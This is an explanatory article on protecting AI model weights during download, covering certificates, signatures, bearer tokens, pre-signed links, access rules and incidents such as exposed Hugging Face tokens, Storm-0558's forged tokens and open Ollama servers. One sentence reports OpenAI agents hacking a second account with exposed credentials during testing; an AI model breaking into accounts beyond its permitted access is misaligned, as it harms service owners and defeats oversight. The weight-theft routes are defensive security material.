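# Identity Binding for Access to AI Models: Certificates, Hardware Proof and Loose Access Control

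## What a model download request contains and what the server must check

A trained AI model is a set of files. Most companies that sell access to a proprietary model keep those files on their own servers and answer queries over the internet, so their customers never hold a copy. The files are still sometimes transferred, when engineers copy a model between data centres, certain customers run it on their own machines, or phone makers send parts of it to handsets. Each transfer starts when a program requests a file from a server, and anyone who can get the server to send the files can obtain the model.

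Identity binding ties a model download request to one known person, program or machine (the requester) using something that others cannot copy or imitate. Its tools, such as digital certificates and secret keys locked inside chips, come from ordinary computer security. AI models are unusual things to protect with these tools because a few files hold so much value and the owner can do little after a copy leaks.

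### The files and what a copy is worth

A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Much smaller files describe the architecture, meaning how many layers the network has and how they connect. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct Files*, the file list of a model that Meta released to the public, includes thirty weight files of between 4 and 5 gigabytes each, a licence and an 813-byte main configuration file. Companies also keep checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from partway through training, and adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust a model to one customer's needs. The term "model artefact" covers all of these. In *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI sold as a cloud service, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) call weights and adapters the provider's most valuable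 assets.

The size of a weight file is the number of weights times the bits each one takes up. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, whose 124 million weights at 16 bits each come to 0.248 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 140 gigabytes. Harvard Edge's *How Much Memory Does Llama-3 70B Actually Need?* (2026) gives the same figure and states that rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to 35 gigabytes but lowers accuracy by roughly 2 to 5%.

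Suppose a company has trained a model of that size and keeps the weights secret. One customer, a hospital, will not send patient records to anyone else's computers, so the contract lets one named server in the hospital's machine room download the 140 gigabytes and run the model there. Zhou and colleagues describe such private deployments as common in healthcare, finance and government.

The hospital's copy matches the company's original bit for bit, so it works exactly as well, and so would a stolen copy. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, someone who holds the weights needs only the architecture and computing power to run the model without restriction or monitoring. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. RAND put the price of the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one),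 against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The hardware for the hospital's model is also modestly priced, since two Nvidia H100s, widely used AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, hold the full weights and one holds the 4-bit version. A competitor with a stolen copy could serve it to customers at negligible marginal cost, according to *CloakLM* (2026). The weights can even reveal some of the methods used to make them, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

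Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that weights are discrete files, which a company can gather in one place and guard. This makes them easier to protect than know-how, which leaks through conversations and glimpsed screens. RAND adds that the biggest models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice. Size offers little protection for a 140-gigabyte model, because a connection of 10 gigabits per second, ordinary inside a data centre, moves the whole file in under two minutes.

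Stealing a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and cannot reverse it by taking the file back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capabilities, notes that a company hosting a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of queries, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The company can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The paper discusses weights released on purpose, but the same applies to stolen ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that websites can deter casual users by taking a model down, but determined users find a copy elsewhere. It adds that thieves of a closed model would probably not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that lead its developer to keep safeguards on.

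The company also loses control of the hospital's lawful copy. If the contract ends badly, the company can close the hospital's account, which prevents further downloads but does not affect the 140 gigabytes already on the hospital's disks. Unless the company has held something back, such as a key needed to read the file, it cannot control that copy after sending it, which is why the checks before sending matter so much.

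### What arrives at the server

The hospital's request specifies a file and a version. It also includes a claim that the sender is the hospital's server and some evidence for that claim. The company's server also has the time and the network address the traffic came from.

The evidence is the only part of the request that can give the server much assurance. Anyone can type the hospital's name, and a network address shows only where the traffic last came from, which may be a machine that somebody else is using as a relay. A model of this size comes in dozens of files, so one download takes dozens of requests. The server must either repeat the check for each request or issue a token after the first check and accept it in place of later ones. Such a token is often a bearer credential, which, like a password, works for anyone who holds a copy.

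### Authentication, keys and signatures

Authentication means checking that a requester is who or what it says it is. The Digital Identity Guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute, divide this work among several roles. A credential service provider enrolls the requester, called the claimant, and binds an authenticator, such as a password, device or secret key, to an account. A verifier later confirms the claimant's identity by checking that the claimant possesses and controls the authenticator. The relying party, the service the claimant wants to use, grants access based on the verifier's result. The company in the example may well fill all these roles itself.

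Enrolment is easy to overlook because it happens once, perhaps months before any download. Somebody at the company has to make sure that the key on file came from the hospital. If an impostor's key is added to the account at that point, every later check will accept the impostor's requests, even though the checks are working correctly.

A key is a long number, and the most useful keys for this purpose come in pairs. The hospital's server generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the company. The hospital can use the private key to compute a digital signature for any message. The signature is another long number that depends on both the key and the message, and anyone with the public key can check that it matches the message. Changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. The scheme is designed so that nobody can feasibly produce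 a valid signature without the private key or derive the private key from the public one.

This gives the company a way to test the hospital's claim without ever learning its secret. The company's server picks a random number *r* that it has never used before and sends it over. The hospital's server returns

*s* = Sign(private key, *r*),

and the company computes Verify(public key, *r*, *s*), which comes out as either valid or invalid. The method goes by the name of proof of possession. The number has to be fresh, since otherwise an eavesdropper who had recorded yesterday's *s* could send it again today. Real protocols sign rather more than *r*. In NIST's definition an authentication protocol may also demonstrate that the claimant is talking to the intended verifier, which matters to a hospital that does not want to install a model from a stranger.

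A password travels to the server at every login, and anyone who sees it on the way can use it. A shared secret key is never sent, but both sides hold a copy, so an intruder who reads the company's files can impersonate the hospital. If the company holds only a list of public keys, an intruder who reads it cannot use it to impersonate the hospital.

A valid signature shows only that something in control of the hospital's private key answered just now. If the key is stored in an ordinary file and someone has copied the file, the signer could be anywhere. A public key also doesn't include a name, so the company needs a reason to connect it with the hospital. Digital certificates, which are signed statements that a given public key belongs to a given name, provide that connection. Remote attestation, a signed report from a piece of hardware about what device it is and what software it runs, partly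 ties the key to a machine.

### Authorisation, delivery and the log

Once the server has established that the request comes from the hospital, it must decide what the hospital may have. This step is called authorisation, and it relies on a different source of information, a rule that someone at the company wrote. A sensible rule would let the hospital's server read only this version of this one model until the contract expires. It would exclude the training checkpoints and the adapters made for other customers. Security engineers call this principle least privilege, meaning that each requester gets only the rights its task needs. Cryptography can't correct a bad rule. If the hospital's server requested the company's unreleased next model, its signature would still be valid, so only the rule could prevent the download.

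The server then sends the files over an encrypted connection. Encryption converts data into a form that only someone with the right decryption key can read. The company can encrypt the weights on its own disks to protect them if the disks are stolen, and in transit to protect them from eavesdroppers. Neither measure restrains the recipient, whose computer decrypts the weights on arrival. Weights that were encrypted on disk are also exposed in memory while the model runs, because the processor has to work on readable numbers. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research to rank what the field should do. Hardware that shields weights and other sensitive components during use ranked fourth for importance, and a purpose-built tamper-resistant module for weights ranked eighth.

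When the file arrives, the hospital computes its hash to check that it is the right file and undamaged. A hash is a short string that a fixed procedure derives from the file's entire contents. A common kind is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is 813 bytes or 140 gigabytes. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one bit produces a very different hash, and a good procedure makes it infeasible to find two files with the same hash. The company publishes the correct hash with its signature, and the hospital compares it with the hash it computed. Signing software generally signs the hash of a long message instead of the message itself because this is faster. A hash identifies the file, but it doesn't keep anything secret or identify who is requesting the file.

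Finally, the server writes a log entry, which typically records the time, the account, the files, the amount of data and whether the request was allowed. Someone reading the log might wonder why the hospital downloaded the same version three times in a week, or from a new address. But the log shows only the name that the server accepted. If an impostor passed authentication, the entry shows an ordinary download by the hospital, and an investigator who trusts it will start by questioning the wrong people.

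### Three ways a model reaches the wrong hands

The server may accept a false identity. Someone other than the hospital may present a stolen password or a copied key, or the server may not require any evidence of identity. Identity binding is designed to prevent this particular failure, which is a failure of authentication.

A server can also identify the requester correctly but grant it too much access. For example, a request may really come from the hospital's server, but the access rule lets any customer, or anyone inside the company's network, read the entire model store. Binding helps only a little, by letting the company write rules for single machines instead of whole groups, and someone still has to write those rules narrowly. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require flexible read access to the full file, which suggests that the company could narrow access considerably.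 Many staff could use the model through an interface that resists copying.

An authorized recipient can also leak the file. The hospital's server might prove its identity, the rule might permit the download, and the log might be accurate, but a technician at the hospital could still put the weights on the internet. The company's server would have worked correctly, so a stricter identity check would not have prevented the leak. To prevent it, the company would have had to keep some control over the file after delivery.

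The limited public record points mostly to leaks by people who were allowed to have the model. RAND wrote in 2024 of at least one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports behind that count concern Meta's LLaMA, which Meta had been giving to approved researchers in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral, which an early customer's employee had put online. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are compatible if a leak by someone who was allowed to have the file does not count as theft. This record does not show that impostors are rare, because copying leaves the original in place, a successful impostor appears in the log as a customer, and a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet.

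### Distillation leaves the file where it is

A rival can also get much of a model's value without obtaining its files. In distillation, a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller ones. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes distilling somebody else's model by sending millions of queries through the ordinary paid interface and training on the answers.

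A White House memorandum of April 2026 held that foreign companies which distil American models end up with similar, cheaper products that lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A stolen copy of the weight file keeps all of those capabilities. Distillation and weight theft overlap somewhat, since Zhou and colleagues also cite attacks that steal proprietary weights through the query interface, but the defences differ. To detect distillation, a company has to watch the gateway that answers queries and judge whether many ordinary-looking accounts belong to one customer, because the memorandum says the culprits spread their traffic over proxy accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of distilling American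 models on an industrial scale, in efforts that CyberScoop reports go back to 2024. Perfect identity checks on every download would not have prevented the distillation they described, because it does not involve the download server.

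## Forged requests and copied credentials

An impostor who wants the company's model has to send a request that the download server accepts as someone else's. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this attack, called "model slice forgery". In semantic communication, a proposal for future 6G mobile networks, the sender's AI model extracts the meaning of a picture or sentence and transmits only that, and a matching model at the other end rebuilds the content. The two models have to stay synchronized, so the network must keep delivering models and updates from cloud servers to smaller servers near the users, and from there to phones and sensors.

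Networks limit how much data they carry in one piece, so the sender cuts a large model into slices, each holding some of its parameters or structure, and the receiver puts them back together. If a slice arrives damaged, the sender resends only that slice. The 70-billion-weight Llama model is split in much the same way, into thirty weight files. One file won't run by itself, but someone who collects all thirty has the weights.

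Devices in such a network routinely request models, some by paid subscription, so a request for a slice looks like ordinary traffic. Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could imitate such a request. It could get through because of a loose access policy (a failure of authorisation, not authentication) or an error in the system's logic. It could also get through if there is no strong identity binding, such as a digital certificate or a hardware fingerprint.

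Meng and colleagues give the warning in a single paragraph and report no experiment, flawed system or incident to support it. A table in the same survey also uses the name for a different attack, in which the attacker plants their own parameters on a user's device, so the slice is false rather than the request. The problem is plausible, but the survey doesn't show that anyone has it, so the evidence has to come from ordinary cloud services.

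An impostor gets through by exploiting what the server fails to verify. The server may accept a name without proof. It may accept a genuine credential without checking who holds it, or a forged one because its signature is valid. It may also correctly identify a trusted program but fail to check on whose behalf the program is making the request.

### A name with nothing behind it

Suppose the company's server keeps a list of its customers' machines by serial number and sends the weights in reply to any request that includes a number on the list. The server doesn't check that the request came from the machine with that number, so anyone who has seen the number can use it to get the weights. People routinely share serial numbers to tell machines apart. The manufacturer prints the number on the case, the hospital's inventory software records it, and technicians read it out over the phone when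 they call for support.

The company could choose a long random number instead and tell only the hospital. That would help, but the number would then be a password, with a password's weaknesses. Reading more details from the machine, such as its processor type and disk size, doesn't help much if the requester's own software reports them and the server can't check them.

Engineers are most tempted to use such a design on a private network, where they may assume that outsiders can't reach the server. An intruder who controls one machine on that network could then use it to impersonate others.

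### Credentials that work for whoever holds them

Many services do ask for evidence, very often a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out a standard way to use these tokens on the web.

The hospital's server proves its identity once, to a separate authorisation server, and attaches the token it gets back to each file request. The storage servers only have to check that the token is valid, however the hospital proved its identity. The token can also carry limits, such as which files it covers and when it expires.

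Jones and Hardt describe several attacks that use tokens. An attacker might invent a token or alter a real one, for example to extend its life. An attacker might also present a token meant for one server to another that wrongly accepts it (redirect), or reuse a token that somebody else has already used (replay). The issuer can prevent alteration by signing the token's contents, and redirect by naming the intended server in the token. Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers from reading the token in transit. None of these measures stops someone from using a copy that leaks at either end, from a laptop, a log file or a program's source code, because the copy is identical to the original, including the signature.

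Expiry is the main protection that remains. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less, and claim only that this reduces the impact of a leak. It helps a great deal when a token is found late, since a one-hour token that a programmer pasted into public code in March no longer works in April. It helps much less against someone who finds the token quickly and wants to copy a file. On a data-centre connection, an hour is long enough to copy the hospital's model about thirty times, and expiry has no effect on copies already made. A program that needs a new token every hour must also keep a longer-lived credential to get one, which a thief will prefer to steal.

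A pre-signed link is a bearer token in the form of a web address. AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* explains how these links work in Amazon's storage service. Someone with permission to read a file signs a request in advance, specifying the file, the operation and an expiry time. Anyone who opens the link before it expires gets the file, without needing an account. AWS allows a link to cover a file of up to 5 terabytes, so one link could deliver the hospital's whole model. The company would not have to set up an account for the hospital or change its storage rules.

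AWS calls these links bearer tokens "in essence". They can be used repeatedly until they expire, at most seven days after creation, or sooner if the credentials used to sign them expire first. Jones and Hardt advise against putting bearer tokens in page addresses, because browsers and web servers keep addresses in histories and logs that may be poorly protected. Services that use pre-signed links can't follow this advice, because the address is the token.

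The expiry time on a link also restricts downloads less than it seems to. AWS checks it only when a request arrives, so a download that starts just before the deadline continues past it. If the connection drops after the deadline, the download can't restart. This can inconvenience an honest customer more than a thief with a fast connection, who would finish long before the deadline. On a line of 100 megabits per second, the hospital would need just over three hours to fetch the model as a single file. With a one-hour link, it would have to ask the company for a new one if the download were interrupted after the first hour.

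The storage owner can also refuse links older than a set limit, such as ten minutes, or requests from outside a particular network. The network restriction is a rough form of identity binding. It makes a copied link useless to most people who find it, but an intruder already inside the hospital's network could still use it.

#### Exposed tokens for AI models

Programmers leave many credentials in public places. In November 2023 Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security searched public code for access tokens to Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models, publicly or privately. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, reported finding 1,681 tokens that still worked. They gave access to accounts at 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Tokens belonging to 655 users allowed changes as well as reading, and 77 of those allowed changes to an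 organisation's files. The tokens also gave access to more than ten thousand private models.

For each of those models, the server would have sent the files to anyone who presented a valid token. Anyone who could search public code could find one, so possession of a Hugging Face token was poor evidence of identity at the time. Lanyado's count does not show that any thief had used the tokens, and it does not separate valuable models from abandoned experiments.

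Hugging Face had already announced the end of an older kind of token, which belonged to a whole organisation. Its software library for programmers refused to log in with these tokens, but its servers still accepted them for reading, and Lanyado downloaded a private Microsoft model with one. The library's refusal offered little protection because the library runs on the requester's computer, which the requester controls. After Lanyado's report, Hugging Face stopped accepting the old tokens for reading too. Many of the affected organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their exposed tokens on the day they heard. Lanyado urged Hugging Face to scan for exposed tokens and revoke them itself, as the code-sharing site GitHub already did with its own.

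KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a private key on GitHub for two months, during which anyone who found it could have queried private models apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. The report does not indicate that the key also gave access to the models' weights. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that four other services accepted publicly exposed credentials as proof of identity in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved AI models that OpenAI was testing.

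### Tokens signed with a stolen key

A thief who copies a token gets one customer's access until the token expires. Stealing the key the issuer uses to sign tokens lets a thief create new ones in any customer's name, with any expiry date. The log could then show the hospital as the recipient of a stolen model, even if the hospital had guarded its own credentials perfectly.

In the best-documented case of this kind, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, read email in Microsoft's Exchange Online service in May and June 2023. It read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024)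 by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel the US government set up to investigate major cyber incidents. The Board concluded that the intrusion should never have succeeded.

Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. Later that year, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether after an outage linked to the manual replacement process. It had no alarm to warn staff that an old key was still active. A consumer key should still have opened only consumer mailboxes. But Microsoft, at customers' request, had begun listing its consumer and business keys in one place without adequately updating its token-checking software to tell them apart, so the government's mail servers accepted tokens signed with a consumer key. This flaw closely resembles the redirect problem that Jones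 and Hardt had described eleven years earlier.

Microsoft's servers confirmed that the signatures were valid, but no step in the process checked whether the key was allowed to sign tokens for this kind of account or whether Microsoft had issued the token.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert that watched a log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. When the department reported the problem on 16 June, Microsoft first assumed that someone had stolen ordinary credentials or broken into a device, and it took ten days to discover the forged tokens. Network addresses would not have reliably exposed the group, since it sometimes connected through machines near its targets. Ryan Galluzzo of NIST says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the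 AI era* that attacks become much harder to detect once someone has a signing key, because the tokens they sign look legitimate.

Nobody has established how Storm-0558 got the key. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a file that records a computer's memory when a program fails, but it later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key. In 2021, the group had captured an authentication token through an engineer's compromised device and replayed it to enter Microsoft's corporate network as that engineer. Microsoft believes the two intrusions are connected, though the Cyber Safety Review Board notes that Microsoft has produced no specific evidence for this. If Microsoft is right, a copied bearer credential helped the group get the key it used to forge the others.

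The Board recommended several remedies, which address different kinds of theft. A service can record every token it issues in a database and reject any token that isn't there. Google has rebuilt its identity system to rely on this method as far as possible. It would catch a forged token but not a copied one, because the copied token is in the database. A service can also tie each token to a key that the requester must prove it holds. This stops a thief who has only a copied token, but a thief with the issuer's signing key could forge a token tied to a key of their own. Using separate signing keys for each customer would limit what one stolen key opens, and replacing keys every month or so would limit how long it works. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a NIST draft for US agencies and their cloud providers, likewise recommends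 limiting the scope of each signing key and naming the intended recipient in every token.

The Board describes another approach, which avoids tokens. Amazon's customers sign each request separately, and the signature authorises only that specific action, which "can be safely retried". This is a sound design for most actions, because someone who captures the request can only repeat what the customer has already done. Downloading a model is an exception, because repeating the request gives the thief a copy of the weights. Pre-signed links use the same signing method and have the same problem if they leak.

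### A trusted service that asks for someone else

A server can also verify everything about the program that contacts it and still send the model to the wrong party. Suppose the company builds a small web service that makes pre-signed links for its customers. The service must be able to hand out any model, so it has permission to read the whole store. A clinic licensed for one small, older model logs in under its own name and asks for the hospital's model. If the service doesn't check the request against the clinic's licence, it signs the link. The storage server verifies that the signature came from the company's service and sends the clinic the 140-gigabyte model.

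Programmers call this the confused deputy problem. The storage server treats the clinic's request as the service's own, and neither machine checks whether the party who will end up with the file is allowed to have it. The "logical vulnerabilities" that Meng and colleagues mention could include this kind of mistake.

Pre-signed links make the mistake easy because they are meant to pass on access. AWS's *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* describes a common use, in which a system or user with the necessary rights signs a request and shares it with others. The link then carries the signer's rights, regardless of the rights of the person who opens it.

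Better proof of the service's identity would not help here. A certificate with its private key locked inside a chip would identify the service more reliably, but the storage server would still send the same file to the same clinic. The company could instead have the service pass along the clinic's own proof of identity, so that the storage server can apply the clinic's rule. Or it could give the service a separate, narrow set of rights for each customer, so that while handling the clinic's request the service can sign only for the clinic's files. Either change means extra work, because some part of the system has to keep track of every customer's licence at the moment of signing or sending.

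The confusion also makes the download harder to trace. The storage server's log lists the service, and the clinic appears only in the service's log, so an investigator needs both logs and a way to match their entries. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked cloud providers to link all the tokens from a single login and to show those links in the logs they give customers. An investigator could then trace the download through the service to the clinic's account.

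## Access rules that grant too much

The clinic in the last example could have obtained the hospital's model without using the link service if the company's access rules had let every customer read everything.

### The four parts of a decision

An access rule has to settle who may do what to which file, and under what conditions. Security engineers call the requester the subject, the operation the action, and the file the object. The conditions cover whatever else the server can check at that moment, such as the date, the network the request came from and how the requester proved its identity. The decision is a function of all four:

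Permit(subject, action, object, conditions) = yes or no.

When the hospital downloads its model, the subject is the hospital's server, the action is "read", the object is one of the weight files, and the conditions include a date within the contract period. Reading matters most for theft. Write permission is also dangerous because it lets someone replace the weights with a doctored version that every later customer will download.

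Larger systems often use one program to evaluate the access rules and a second to allow or block access to the files accordingly. This protects a file only if every route to it passes through the second program.

### Roles, attributes and default deny

A company with a hundred customers and several hundred files won't write a separate rule for every combination of customer and file. Under role-based access control, it defines roles such as "customer" or "release engineer", gives each role a set of permissions, and assigns accounts to roles. When an engineer changes jobs, an administrator updates their permissions by changing their role. But everyone in a role gets the same permissions. The hospital and the clinic are both customers with licences for different models, so a single customer role gives each of them both models or neither. The company could manage one role per customer if it had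 ten customers, but this would be tedious with a thousand.

Attribute-based access control decides each request by comparing facts about the requester, the file and the circumstances. One rule can serve every customer by allowing "read" if the file's model and version match the requester's licence and the licence has not expired. The hospital and the clinic can read different files because their licences differ. But a correct rule can still grant too much access if the records are wrong. If somebody labels the unreleased model with the older model's name, the clinic can download it. It's also harder to find out who can read a particular file, because someone has to run the rule for every possible requester.

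A server needs a default for requests that no access rule covers. Under default deny, it refuses them. If an administrator forgets a rule, a customer gets locked out, and the complaint reveals the mistake. Under default allow, the server grants these requests, so a forgotten rule can leave a file open, and nobody complains because everything works.

Default deny doesn't help when a rule is too broad. A rule that covers "everything in the model store" will also cover the company's next model as soon as an engineer saves the files there, even if nobody decided to share them.

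### A loose rule and a tight one

Suppose the company's loose rule lets any customer account read any file in the model store. The tight rule lets the hospital's server read the files of one version of one model, from the hospital's network, until the contract ends. The clinic has a similar rule for its own small model. The table shows how each policy treats eight requests if the company identifies requesters by password.

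| Request | Loose rule | Tight rule |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's server reads its licensed version | Allowed | Allowed |
| The hospital's server reads the unreleased next model | Allowed | Refused |
| The hospital's server reads another customer's adapter | Allowed | Refused |
| The clinic's server reads the hospital's model | Allowed | Refused |
| The hospital's server reads its model after the contract ends, with its account still open | Allowed | Refused |
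| A thief with the hospital's password reads the hospital's model from elsewhere | Allowed | Refused |
| A thief with the hospital's password reads the hospital's model from inside the hospital's network | Allowed | Allowed |
| The hospital's server overwrites a weight file | Refused | Refused |

The loose rule allows seven of the eight requests, but the company wanted to allow only one. If the company kept that rule and replaced the password with a key that nobody could copy, it would stop the two thieves but not the other four unwanted downloads, because those requesters really are the hospital and the clinic. The tight rule stops those four and one of the thieves, so the company needs both measures to stop all six.

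Loose rules persist because tight ones can block legitimate users. When the company releases a corrected version of the hospital's model, the tight rule blocks the hospital until somebody updates the rule, and an engineer fixing this late at night may well grant access to all versions. People don't report having too much access, so the rule stays loose. The company can compare the permissions each account holds with those it has used, and remove the unused ones. It can also add conditions, such as a second person's approval or a cap on the amount of data transferred.

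### A link that covered the whole account

Microsoft's AI research division published image-recognition models in a public GitHub repository and gave readers a link for downloading them. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, Microsoft Azure's equivalent of Amazon's pre-signed links. A SAS token can restrict which files its holder can reach, what the holder can do to them, from which network and for how long (Microsoft, 2023). These limits roughly match the parts of the decision described above, except that the subject is whoever holds the link.

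Wiz, the cloud-security company that found the link in June 2023, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link's creator had set it to cover the entire storage account, give full control instead of read-only access, and stay valid until October 2051. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Because the link also let its users change files, an outsider could have hidden malicious code in the published models, which were in a file format that can run code when loaded.

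Microsoft cancelled the link two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft found that no customer data had been exposed. Neither company says whether anyone else had used the link, which had been in the repository in some form since July 2020. Azure might not have kept a record, because customers have to switch on usage logs separately for each storage account, according to Wiz.

Strong authentication would not have prevented this exposure. Microsoft wanted anyone to be able to download the models, so it had no identity to check. Requiring every reader to sign in with a key locked inside a chip would have given Microsoft a reliable list of their names, but each of them could still have opened the 38 terabytes.

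The link was originally set to expire on 5 October 2021, which could have limited the damage, but the next day someone extended it by thirty years. Microsoft now recommends that these links last an hour or less. That suits a program that can request a new link, but not a download page that people will visit for years. Wiz suggests keeping public files in a separate storage account, which seems better here because even a link with full control would then give no access to private data.

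Microsoft and Wiz disagree about how much the technology is to blame. Microsoft says the token was badly made, but that Azure Storage and the token feature had no flaw. Wiz objects that a user can create this kind of token on their own computer without leaving any record in Azure, so an administrator may think an account is private when a link to it exists. Cancelling one such token also means replacing the key that signed it, which cancels every other token signed with that key. Microsoft is right that the token worked as designed, but the design let one employee open a whole account for decades without anyone else having to approve it or being able to see it.

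Microsoft's scanner had found this link in the repository, but the system wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed that error and extended GitHub's scanning to flag any Azure token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime.

### Permissions held by the platform

A company that trains models on a cloud platform also depends on access rules it did not write. The platform runs jobs under its own accounts, called service accounts, and their permissions determine what a job can reach.

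Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined these accounts in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running models. Its *ModeLeak* describes two flaws that the team reported to Google. One affected custom training jobs, in which customers run their own code. By default, the service account behind these jobs could read, change and delete all the storage in the customer's project and read all its database tables. This made the account another confused deputy, like the company's link service, because someone with permission only to start a training job could use the job to reach data that their own account could not open.

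The other flaw exposed the models themselves. When a customer deployed a model to answer queries, it ran under a service account that could read every other deployed model in the project. These included adapters that customers had made by fine-tuning Google's large language models. Google's web console had disabled the export button for those models, but the service account could still read the adapters from the platform's storage. Hugging Face had made a similar mistake by blocking old tokens in its software library while its servers still accepted them.

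An attacker would not have needed an account with the victim. If an engineer had downloaded a malicious model from a public website and deployed it, the model's hidden code would have had the service account's access to all the other models. Unit 42 demonstrated this in its own test project and reports no theft from a real customer. Google fixed both flaws.

Better authentication would not have fixed either flaw, because the requests really came from Google's service accounts. The access rules needed to limit which objects each account could reach, for example by letting the account running one model read only that model's files. Unit 42 also advises companies to let very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and to keep test projects separate from live ones. If the company in the running example kept every customer's adapter in a single project, one bad deployment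 could have exposed them all through this flaw.

In 2026, Unit 42 reported that Google's upload software for Vertex AI did not check who owned the storage area before sending a customer's model there, so the files could end up in a stranger's account. Checking the recipient's identity would have helped. After another finding, about the access that AI agents have on the platform, Unit 42 noted that Google had revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses accounts and resources. Customers need to know what access a service account has to judge whether it has too much.

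### Services that trust anyone who can reach them

The business-software company SAP runs a similar service, SAP AI Core, where many customers train models on shared machines. In *SAPwned*, published in July 2024, Wiz describes how its researchers started as an ordinary customer with basic permissions.

The service lets customers run their own code, so SAP relied mainly on restricting network traffic to keep customers apart. After bypassing this restriction, the researchers found several internal services that required no credentials. Six file stores held code and training data, sorted into folders by customer. A program that installs software on SAP's machines accepted commands from anyone who could connect to it, and the researchers used it to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster.

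With that access, an attacker could have taken other customers' models, data and code, and the passwords and keys to their accounts at other cloud providers. Wiz says no customer data was compromised. SAP made its first repair in February 2024. Twelve days later, Wiz reported two new ways around it, and SAP had fixed everything by 15 May.

Authentication on the internal services would have helped a great deal. Wiz believes that hardening those services could have reduced a complete takeover to a minor incident. The file stores would also have needed a rule that limited each customer to its own folder. The researchers were genuine customers, so neither a stronger customer login nor a check that accepted any valid customer would have stopped them.

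Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware, has a similar weakness by design. Its interface does not require a login. Besides answering questions, it accepts commands to list, copy and delete models, fetch new ones and send stored ones to another server. *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, by the security company Oligo, describes six flaws that Oligo reported to Ollama's maintainers in May 2024. One flaw allowed anyone who could reach the interface to make the server send out any model it held. Oligo called this model theft but did not report any cases of it.

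Ollama's maintainers confirmed four of the flaws and disputed two, including the theft report. They said they recommend putting a proxy or similar filter in front of Ollama to control which functions users can reach. Oligo called it dangerous to assume that people will do this, because many install the program as it comes and don't know they need a filter.

The maintainers' position makes sense for a laptop. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, where the owner and the user are usually the same person. But Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ollama in the Wild* that the standard instructions for running Ollama in a container (a self-contained software package) open it to other machines, and that many tutorials tell readers to do the same. The default has not changed since the dispute. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde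 Spuren* that the local interface still requires no login and that the proxy example in Ollama's documentation doesn't add one.

Requiring a login would have prevented the theft that Oligo feared from the open internet, but it would not have been enough for the hospital. If the hospital ran its licensed model on Ollama and gave four hundred doctors a password, any of them could send the 140 gigabytes of weights to another server, because Ollama does not separate permission to ask questions from permission to export the model. Oligo suggested moving the management functions to a separate network port, as two other model-serving programs do, so that administrators could expose only the question-answering functions.

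### How many model servers are open

In the latest count, the security company Rapid7 scanned the internet on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675 open Ollama servers, according to Cornelißen. Germany, China and the United States each hosted more than a thousand. The model lists on 4,209 of the servers (55%) showed signs of outside access, such as entries that strangers had apparently added.

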